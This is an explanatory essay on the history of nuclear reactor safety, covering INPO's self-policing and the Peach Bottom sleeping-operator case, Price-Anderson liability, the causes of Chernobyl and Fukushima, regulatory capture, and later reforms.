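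Profit is a more likely explanation. Owners had a financial reason to prevent unexpected shutdowns, which stop a reactor from earning money and can also start a chain of events that leads to an accident. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that regulated utilities sold to companies competing in electricity markets. These companies kept more of the profit from running longer, which might have tempted them to neglect safety. Hausman found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, and some measures improved. But profit can also be a reason to keep a damaged reactor running, as the delayed inspection at Davis-Besse shows.

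Better management is the hardest explanation to separate from regulation, because the industry began its own inspections at almost the same time as the NRC introduced its new rules. Michael Markley, an engineer on the staff of the NRC's advisory committee, noted that the industry paper "appears to promote the notion" that using risk information led directly to better performance. The paper's graphs show only that the two happened in the same years. The evidence that the NRC improved safety is therefore stronger for particular changes than for the overall trend. For example, experience and the profit motive had not led Three Mile Island's owners to install a reliable valve indicator in the control room, even after the Davis-Besse incident, and the NRC then required one at every plant.

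## Could the nuclear industry police itself?

Before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities paid little attention to how other utilities ran their reactors. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices in those years. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident at one company's reactor then held up new licences for all of them, and another accident might have closed the whole industry. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, in Claims Journal, quotes the chairman of one utility: "We sink or swim together." Rees calls the utilities hostages of each other because none could protect itself just by running its own plants well.

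President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying the regulator. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### Grades read out behind closed doors

The utilities fund INPO, a non-profit company whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, according to the chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't do.

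The fullest outside description of INPO's method is *Changing Business as Usual* by the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. The commission wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants just for that visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where they also tested operators on simulated emergencies. They judged the plant against the industry's best practice, whereas NRC inspectors check whether it obeys federal rules.

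INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and the rest a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain on the spot what had gone wrong. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut down the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

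Since 2021 INPO has put less effort into inspecting its best plants. Full reviews now alternate with visits by teams that can be as small as four people, and staff in Atlanta follow each plant's data in between.

INPO also reviews the training of plant staff. An accrediting board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Plants report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, which passes the lessons to other plants without naming the one that reported them. This reporting system addresses the failure that preceded the Three Mile Island accident, when nobody told the plant's operators about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

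INPO membership is voluntary, but leaving would be very hard because an owner would risk losing its mandatory insurance. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, sells it. NEIL requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight elsewhere, and no owner has tried the second option. NEIL also charges less for plants with good INPO grades.

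### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The most detailed account is a letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, one of the company's executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors warned the company's top two executives early, in December 1984, that performance was declining. They came back a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. They had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their work, according to *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The insurer was also supposed to receive INPO's reports, under an arrangement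 from November 1984.

None of this changed the plant much. In June 1986 the NRC published its own criticism of complacent and defensive management. INPO inspected again in October and raised the grade to 4, and in November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. Time's *Wake Me If It's a Meltdown* reported that operators had been regularly sleeping on duty for at least five months when the NRC found out the following spring. The habit had therefore started by about the time INPO raised the grade, though a team that visits for two weeks is unlikely to see people asleep.

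In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. The NRC received the tip on 24 March 1987, confirmed it, and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March. Staff later told company investigators that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that another time only one person had been there while the reactors were running. Operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights.

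The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter contradicts this, although he had every reason to claim the credit.

INPO was more effective after the plant closed. At Everett's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but in August the company sent the NRC a plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate then told a committee of the board that the plan might well get the NRC's permission to restart, but that any improvements were "not likely to be sustained" because the company's headquarters had not changed.

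The NRC also doubted the plan. On 14 September the executives told the commissioners that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave them what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month INPO inspected again and returned the grade to 5. When its team presented the results in late October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

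In his January letter, Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs or faced other penalties, but apparently nobody at headquarters had. He asked Everett to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Everett was still chief executive on 12 February, when he signed a statement in the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). The Oil Spill Commission reports that several top executives eventually lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism. The NRC proposed a record $1.25 million fine for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

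INPO had been right about the problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years but had not gotten the company to fix them. The shutdown, which only the NRC could order, was probably the main reason the board listened. INPO then made sure the board heard its own executives blamed, and insisted on more than the plan it thought might satisfy the NRC.

Pate was less convincing when he complained that the company was adding too many outside monitors, since outside monitors had exposed the sleeping. The reforms also did not solve the problem permanently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes a second case at Peach Bottom, in which security guards slept on duty, again with managers' knowledge. That case led to a mild NRC finding in 2008.

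### What each owner would owe

The owners are also tied together by money. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors, and it limits what they must pay the public after an accident. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the amounts as of July 2025:

1. Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.
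2. If the damage is greater, the owner of every reactor in the scheme pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. This is the retrospective premium. With 95 reactors it can raise about $15 billion.
3. If that is not enough, each owner can owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

Congress has promised to consider further relief if the damage exceeds the total of about $16 billion.

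| Damage to the public | Private insurance pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (the bill for Three Mile Island) | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $8 billion | $500 million | $7.5 billion ÷ 95 = $79 million | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $158 million + $7.9 million = $166 million | About $3.7 billion |

In the $8 billion case, a company with ten reactors would owe $790 million for an accident at another company's plant. The company that caused the accident would owe no more per reactor than the others.

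Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, argued that charging equal premiums misses a chance to make reactors safer. The NRC had set no common deadline for some of the changes it required after Three Mile Island, such as new control-room displays. An owner who waited could buy the equipment more cheaply but ran a higher accident risk in the meantime. Dubin and Rothwell calculated the most profitable installation date for an average plant, assuming that the new system would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 3 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000.

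| Maximum retrospective premium | Delay if all owners pay the same | Delay if installing the system cuts the premium by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (the law in 1987) | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

Raising everyone's premium from $5 million to $105 million speeds up installation by less than five months. Adding the 30 percent discount at the $105 million premium speeds it up by almost three more years.

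Some rough arithmetic with their figures shows why. Suppose the premium is $65 million. Under equal premiums, the new system saves its owner money only by making an accident at its own plant less likely. That is worth

$65 million × 0.00003 = about $2,000 a year.

With the discount, the owner saves $19.5 million whenever any reactor has an accident. In a fleet of 100 reactors the chance of that is about 3 percent a year, so the discount is worth

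$19.5 million × 0.03 = $585,000 a year.

The model assumes that owners calculate carefully and cannot pass the premium on to their customers. Somebody would also have to measure each plant's risk fairly, and every discount would mean a higher bill for another owner. Dubin and Rothwell report that plants with more equipment failures and operator errors installed the new displays sooner, as their theory predicts. But the NRC may have pushed those plants harder.

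A Senate bill of the time would have allowed lower premiums for less hazardous plants, but it did not pass. Ordinary private premiums did vary with safety in 1987, from 20 percent below the standard rate to 30 percent above it, but they averaged only $800,000 a year. Dubin and Rothwell estimated that a reactor disabled by an accident would cost its owner $100 million a year, even after customers had paid for most of the replacement power. The average annual premium was therefore equal to about three days of that cost.

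### Is the cap a subsidy?

The liability cap is a subsidy in the sense that the public or the victims would bear any damage above it, and owners pay nothing for that protection. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is, which nobody can measure well. Suppose an accident above the cap would leave $100 billion unpaid. The protection would be worth $100,000 per reactor each year if such accidents happen once in a million reactor-years, and $10 million if they happen once in 10,000.

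The cap probably makes owners only a little less careful, and mainly about the very largest accidents. Even with the cap, an owner has a great deal to lose. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost an estimated $1 billion, about 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Several bills in the 1985–86 Congress would have made owners liable for all the damage, but in practice that liability would have ended when the company went bankrupt. If Dubin and Rothwell are right, the equal premiums do more harm than the cap.

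Fear of more shutdowns is a better explanation for why the utilities founded INPO than their shared liability for accidents. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and wants Congress to repeal the Price-Anderson Act, argues that they founded INPO when they realised that the act had made them one another's insurers. That can't have been the main reason, because the most an owner could owe was still only $5 million per reactor in 1987, and the claims from Three Mile Island never exceeded the first layer of insurance.

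Devanney thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC but wasteful, because it is a monopoly under the control of large utilities. He would let plants choose among competing inspectors, as shipowners do. That would give inspectors a reason to be lenient. To prevent this, he would require insurers to approve the inspectors, which might work if the insurers stood to lose enough.

### How much credit INPO deserves

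INPO's president told the Oil Spill Commission in 2010 that a typical American reactor produced about 91 percent of its maximum output, up from about 63 percent in the 1980s. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to roughly none, and workers' radiation exposure to a sixth of its earlier level, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

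These gains are real, but the NRC's new rules, experience and the profit motive probably contributed too. Devanney, who admires INPO, attributes much of the rise in output in the 1980s to demand for electricity catching up with the number of power stations. High output is also only indirect evidence of safety.

INPO's actions at particular plants are better evidence. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had dealt with a safety problem. Rees's interviews are also good evidence that executives felt pressure from their peers, though they can't show how many accidents that pressure prevented.

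A stronger test would be to see whether plants with poor grades later had more near misses, and whether they improved faster than plants that only the NRC had criticised. Outsiders can't run this test because the grades are secret. The NRC's public ratings don't help much because they hardly distinguish one plant from another. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

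INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because, it says, plant staff would stop speaking frankly if others could use the reports against them. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, consider this arrangement well balanced, because the grades stay private while lessons about operating procedures become public. But the secrecy kept people living near Peach Bottom from knowing that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their lowest grade.

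The clearest failure of this system was at Davis-Besse, where workers found a corroded reactor lid in early 2002. Acid had been eating into the steel for years, so INPO's inspectors must have visited while the hole was growing. The industry already knew of the danger and had set up a programme on the decay of reactor materials in 1998. In 2003 INPO began sending special teams to look for leaks and corrosion. Its earlier reports on the plant are private, so the public can't tell whether its inspectors missed the signs or the owner ignored a warning, as Philadelphia Electric had. The NRC missed the hole, so a second inspector adds less protection when both rely on what the owner tells them.

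### Could other industries copy it?

INPO works under unusually favourable conditions. It deals with a couple of dozen companies that run a few types of reactor at fixed sites, and an accident at any of them would hurt all the rest. The Oil Spill Commission thought that an accident at one oil company would also hurt the others, but that oil companies are more numerous and varied, work in changing places, and worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors. The commission still recommended a similar body for the oil industry, provided that it was independent of the industry's lobbying group.

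A strong regulator also matters. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission gave two examples of what can happen without that backing. In 2004 American financial regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the regulators abandoned as a failure in 2008. Electric utilities, including some that owned reactors, had promised to manage their toxic coal ash voluntarily, but in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

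The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which reactor operators founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, tries to do INPO's work worldwide. It sends teams of 18 to 25 experts to inspect members' plants and circulates reports of mishaps. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, which covers plants in countries including the United States, Canada, China and South Africa.

WANO's sanctions are weaker than INPO's. Blandford and May describe WANO as an advisory body and doubt that INPO's model will transfer easily to countries with different laws and priorities. No single regulator backs WANO, and owners in different countries have much less money at stake in one another's accidents. After an American accident, an international treaty would add at most about $57 million, compared with the $15 billion that American owners could owe. American export controls have also reduced what INPO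 can share with WANO in recent years.

Blandford and May find that the industry has learned unevenly from its mistakes, especially across borders. In 1999, the Le Blayais plant in France flooded without releasing radioactivity. Twelve years later, the tsunami defences at Fukushima were still inadequate.

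## What did Chernobyl and Fukushima change?

Japan had a little over eleven years between the flood at Le Blayais and the Fukushima accident to learn from that flood. Soviet engineers had a more direct warning two and a half years before the Chernobyl accident, when they measured, in the reactor itself, the fault that probably destroyed it. In both countries, people in the industry knew about the weakness, but nobody with the power to fix it did so in time.

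### A reactor that sped up when its water boiled

Most reactors use water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. If the water boils away, the chain reaction weakens by itself. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. More steam therefore left more neutrons free to split atoms, which raised the power and made still more steam.

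At normal power, hotter fuel absorbed enough extra neutrons to keep this feedback in check. At low power, the steam effect could win.

About half a percent of the neutrons from fission, a share engineers call β, emerge late, some of them many seconds afterwards. While *k* exceeds 1 by less than β, the reaction's growth depends on these late neutrons, so there is time to control it. Beyond that point, power can multiply many times within a second. According to the RBMK's design documents, a complete loss of water would eventually shut the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that it would instead raise *k* by about five times β, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints the report of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

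The control rods had a separate fault. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as each one came down, its graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

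This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted. But Shteynberg's commission cites a calculation showing that, with the equivalent of only seven rods still in the core, pressing the emergency button would have sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

### Why the operators didn't know

In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. But in 1976 a commission set up by the ministry that had designed the reactor recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission took this as a sign that the ministry's commission actually blamed the design. Nobody installed the system, and the Chernobyl staff never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

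In late 1983, physicists measured the rod fault while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the new fourth unit at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other plants about the fault and said he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, which would have been too loose anyway. The IAEA's advisers think most people involved believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

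Plants had a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 control rods must stay in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that officials had added the rule after the Leningrad accident, and that staff thought its purpose was to keep power even across the core. They did not know that breaking it could make pressing the emergency button dangerous. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it, and no alarm sounded when the figure fell too low.

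The regulator was in a poor position to object because until 1984 it was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design. Shteynberg's commission found that the design broke the safety rules in force when officials approved it. Cost-cutting also made the design more dangerous. A 1965 draft had 68 emergency rods, each with an absorber as long as the core was high. The final version had about 20, with shorter absorbers. To save money, operators also kept fuel in the core longer, which strengthened the steam feedback.

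### The night of 25–26 April 1986

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. The designers meant to use a turbine that was still spinning down to power the pumps after a power failure, until the diesel generators took over. The plant should have tested this before the reactor entered service.

1. Operators started reducing power early on 25 April. That afternoon the electricity controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at half power until 23:10. Xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core.
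2. At 00:28 power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of full power. The first Soviet account blamed an operator, while later ones are unsure of the cause.
3. The operators pulled out nearly all the rods to overcome the xenon. By about 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts. The test plan called for at least 700, but they went ahead. A later calculation put the rods left in the core at the equivalent of eight.
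4. All eight main pumps were running, and the water entering the core was close to boiling.
5. At 01:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed down, and more of the water boiled.
6. At 01:23:40 somebody pressed the emergency button. Alarms for excessive power went off three seconds later.
7. Fuel channels burst. The space around the core could withstand two bursting at once, but many more did, and the pressure lifted the reactor's massive lid and tore open the rest.

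Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl accident, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986 and later resettled another 210,000 or so.

Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the staff had caused the Chernobyl accident through an extremely improbable series of violations. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this, then changed their minds in 1992. Some of the supposed violations, such as running below 700 megawatts, had not broken any rule. The advisers still blamed the crew for changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and so had a stake in the question, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the only answer is to forbid the use of a reactor that can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid.

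The crew made serious mistakes, but Dyatlov has the stronger case about prevention. Soviet psychologists found the Chernobyl staff no better or worse than staff at other plants, so a different crew might well have made the same mistakes.

### Repairing the other reactors

The Soviet government announced its main repairs less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident. It could move that fast because engineers had proposed most of them years earlier.

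| | April 1986 | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in *k* if all the water turns to steam | About 5β | About 1β |
| Emergency shutdown | 18 seconds | 12 seconds, plus 24 fast rods that act within 2.5 seconds |
| Water below a withdrawn rod's graphite | 1.25 metres | None |
| Rods that must stay in the core | Equivalent of 15 | Equivalent of 30, normally 43 to 48 |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

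The fast rods lower *k* by at least 2β, about twice as much as boiling all the water would now raise it. Tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed that the rods work as intended, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. The changes did not add Western-style containment buildings to the reactors.

The RBMK accident record since Chernobyl is weaker evidence for the repairs than it looks. By the World Nuclear Association's dates, RBMKs had run for about 80 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 480 since. Even if the repairs had made no difference, a single accident at a random point in those 560 reactor-years would have had about a one-in-seven chance of falling in the first 80. The case for the repairs is strong, but it rests mainly on the physics and the tests.

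Ukraine kept running Chernobyl's other reactors until 2000. Russia still has seven reactors of the same type, the RBMK, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. They are expected to close by the mid-2030s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia*.

### Treaties and closures

Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders, and within five months governments agreed on two binding treaties, one requiring countries to warn others of an accident and the other covering emergency help. The Option Space, a policy newsletter, argues that this speed depended on the IAEA already existing and having technical staff whom both Cold War blocs trusted. Fukushima led only to a voluntary action plan.

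The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, aims to prevent accidents. Its members promise, among other things, to separate their regulators from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years each government reports on its own reactors, the others send written questions, and they all discuss the answers in Vienna. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, so it relies on governments not wanting to be embarrassed in front of their peers.

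Japan went through four peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety before 2011 while its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require owners to upgrade old reactors to limit lasting contamination. The United States, Russia and other members objected, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

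The European Union had much more leverage over countries that wanted to join. It judged that eight of their older Soviet-built reactors could not reach acceptable standards at reasonable cost, and made closing them a condition of membership.

| Country | Reactors | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 and 2 | 2002 |
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 2006 |
| Slovakia | Bohunice V1, two reactors | 2006 and 2008 |
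| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 and 2 (both RBMKs) | 2004 and 2009 |

Bulgaria had earlier promised to close its four reactors by 1998 in exchange for help with safety, and Slovakia had promised to close its two by 2000. Both missed their deadlines. The offer of EU membership, along with €2.85 billion that the EU pledged to the three countries, succeeded where technical aid had failed. The World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* criticizes the policy, noting that Slovakia had only recently refurbished its reactors. The association represents the industry, but the objection is reasonable, since refurbishment makes a reactor safer and closing it then removes less risk.

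The repairs to the RBMKs almost certainly reduced risk the most. They started within weeks, dealt directly with the known faults, and have covered most of those 480 reactor-years. The EU closures eliminated the risk from the reactors they shut, but they came 16 to 23 years after Chernobyl. They removed only about 30 reactor-years from the original 30-year design lives, or about 150 if each reactor would otherwise have run 15 years past its design life. The convention probably did the least, though it may have helped some regulators argue for more independence at home.

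### The wave that TEPCO had calculated

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s to withstand a tsunami of about 3 metres, and in 2002 it raised that figure to 5.7 metres. The four oldest reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* cites the Japanese government's conclusion that the design relied on folklore and traces of past tsunamis and did not properly consider how often great earthquakes recur.

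In 2002 a government committee warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off eastern Japan, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Executives doubted the assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study it, and built no new defences in the meantime. The company reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site.

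Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for the Fukushima accident, partly because a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the tsunami, which was larger overall and came from a different direction. In 2025 it let stand the acquittal of two former executives on negligence charges. Waterproof rooms and a few more air-cooled generators on higher ground were another option, and would have cost far less than a seawall. One such generator at the sixth reactor stayed dry, and operators used it to save the fifth and sixth reactors.

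The first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi lost nearly all power. The control rooms went dark, and workers wired up car batteries to read the gauges. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel then blew up three reactor buildings, and the explosions delayed work on neighbouring reactors. About 150,000 people left their homes. Under a 1990 Japanese safety guide, designers did not have to plan for a long power failure, on the assumption that somebody would repair the lines or the generators.

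Blandford and May object to calling the tsunami a once-in-a-thousand-years event, as if that excused the lack of preparation. If 100 sites each face a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the average gap between such disasters is

1 ÷ (100 × 0.001) = 10 years.

### Regulatory capture

At least five bodies investigated the Fukushima accident, including the government, parliament, an academic society and TEPCO, the plant's operator. TEPCO's own inquiry almost entirely cleared the company. The parliamentary inquiry, as quoted in The National, reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "man-made" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

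The Fukushima inquiry described regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees more than the public. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, its staff moved between regulating and promoting, and it relied on the companies for technical knowledge. According to the inquiry, both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all power. The regulator did not order TEPCO to fix this. The inquiry also found that in the early 1990s officials asked the power companies to help write the justification for not planning for long blackouts.

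Regulatory capture also harmed the companies. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a private body that reviewed the accident ten years later, recounts an earlier finding that operators used official standards as an excuse, saying things like "it's not our fault". A company that treats meeting the government's minimum standards as proof of safety has little reason to look for dangers itself.

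But regulatory capture can't be the whole explanation, because the Onagawa plant, owned by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had the same regulator. It was the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high, yet all three of its reactors shut down safely. Several hundred people who had lost their homes sheltered in the plant's gymnasium.

The main difference between Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi was how high the companies chose to build around 1970. Early estimates for Onagawa also suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres, but Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of Tohoku Electric, knew of a great tsunami in 869 and pressed for a much higher site. The company built at 14.8 metres. TEPCO had lowered its site, originally a bluff about 35 metres high, partly to make pumping seawater easier.

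Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the tsunami, and only one of the five outside power lines survived. Still, a company willing to spend more than its regulator required avoided a disaster.

### Japan, Europe and the United States after 2011

A year after the Fukushima accident, Japan's parties were still arguing about a new regulator. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, separate from the industry ministry. Its 2013 standards applied to existing reactors and covered earthquakes, tsunamis, backup power and terrorist attacks. By then the country had shut nearly all its reactors, so owners had to satisfy the authority before they could earn anything from them. American owners were in a similar position after Three Mile Island.

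No reactor ran in Japan between September 2013 and August 2015. By the end of 2024 the authority had allowed 14 of the 54 pre-accident reactors to restart, including one at Onagawa behind a new 29-metre wall. In 2020 it made a reactor at Sendai shut down because the owner had missed a deadline for counter-terrorism works, and in 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might run beneath it. Both decisions cost the companies a great deal of money, which is good evidence that the authority is independent.

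The EU put its reactors through "stress tests" in 2011 and 2012. Owners had to work out what would happen in an earthquake or flood beyond what the plant was built for, and how long the fuel would stay cool without electricity or cooling water. National regulators checked the answers, and then teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work. Nearly every plant needed improvements, which the European Commission expected to cost a total of €10 billion to €25 billion. The tests forced no plant to close, but they let foreign reviewers question specific walls and pumps, which rarely happens at the convention's meetings.

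In March 2012 the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare for a long loss of power at all its reactors at once. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where a disaster was unlikely to destroy them, and set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can deliver more within 24 hours. Inspectors had found gaps in earlier plans. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, had no agreement with the National Guard to bring in diesel fuel if the main road was blocked, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

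The equipment is useful because no one has to predict what will cut off the power, but staff must connect it in time and it must survive the same disaster as the plant. In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 against a general requirement to protect it from floods and earthquakes worse than the plant was originally designed to withstand, leaving the agency to decide plant by plant.

### How long the chance lasts

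For a short period after each accident, governments were willing to pass measures that had seemed too expensive or disruptive before. The Soviet Union made changes within weeks that its engineers had been proposing for a decade. The 2019 American vote suggests that the willingness to spend fades within several years.

Safety measures also tend to fit the accident that prompted them. Chernobyl led to new control rods and a treaty on notifying other countries of an accident, and Fukushima led to seawalls and backup generators. More general measures are likely to stay useful for longer. The stress tests that followed Fukushima were not designed for war, but they covered loss of power, which war can also cause. Ukraine took part in them, and its Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia occupied in 2022, has since depended repeatedly on backup power, including a month on diesel generators in autumn 2025.

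Filtered vents are a partial exception to both patterns. They let operators release steam from a containment building before it bursts, while trapping most of the radioactive particles. Sweden decided on them after Three Mile Island and fitted the first in 1985 at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. France, Germany and Switzerland followed after Chernobyl. Although they didn't build reactors like Chernobyl's, they concluded that any core might melt, probably because fallout had landed on them and many of their voters already distrusted nuclear power. The United States later chose not to require the vents. No operator has yet needed one in an accident, so the evidence that they work comes from tests.

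Some owners and regulators acted without waiting for a meltdown. The sea walls at Le Blayais were up to 5.2 metres high when the 1999 storm sent water over them. The owner had announced a plan to raise them to 5.7 metres but delayed the work. The flood disabled one of the two pairs of pumps that supplied essential cooling water to the first reactor. France then spent about €110 million protecting most of its at-risk plants from flooding.

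In Japan, a new official tsunami map led the owner of the Tokai plant to raise the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The owner had finished most of the work about six months before the March 2011 tsunami, which reached 5.4 metres there. Water got through an unsealed opening and stopped one pump, but the others kept the reactor cool.

Blandford and May find that the industry has more readily adopted changes that also make a plant run better, such as clearer procedures, than costly defences against a disaster that may never come. Flood walls are one of those costly defences, so someone usually has to insist on them. The NRC ordered the owner of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska to protect the plant against floods up to 1,014 feet above sea level, and the owner contested the order for a time. In June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant and rose to almost 1,007 feet, about two feet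 below the top of the existing defences.

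## Did reactor safety rules cost more than they were worth?

Flood walls, spare generators and inspectors raise the price of nuclear electricity. Critics of the NRC argue that its rules raised the price so much that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and that the pollution killed far more people than extra reactors would have. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *Electricity generation and health* that European coal plants caused about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas plants 2.8 and nuclear plants less than 0.1. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, replacing it with coal would kill about 190 people a year, and replacing it with gas about 22.

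Those death rates are uncertain, but the ranking isn't in much doubt. It is harder to show that safety rules were what stopped the reactors.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

The best-known argument that reactor safety rules cost more than they were worth is in Bernard Cohen's *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, blamed "regulatory ratcheting", in which regulators kept tightening requirements and never loosened them, for quadrupling the cost of a plant. He wrote that new requirements during the 1970s raised the amount of steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, concrete by 27 percent and piping by 50 percent. Those increases are far too small to quadruple the cost by themselves, so the rest would have to come from delay and from tearing out finished work when the rules changed.

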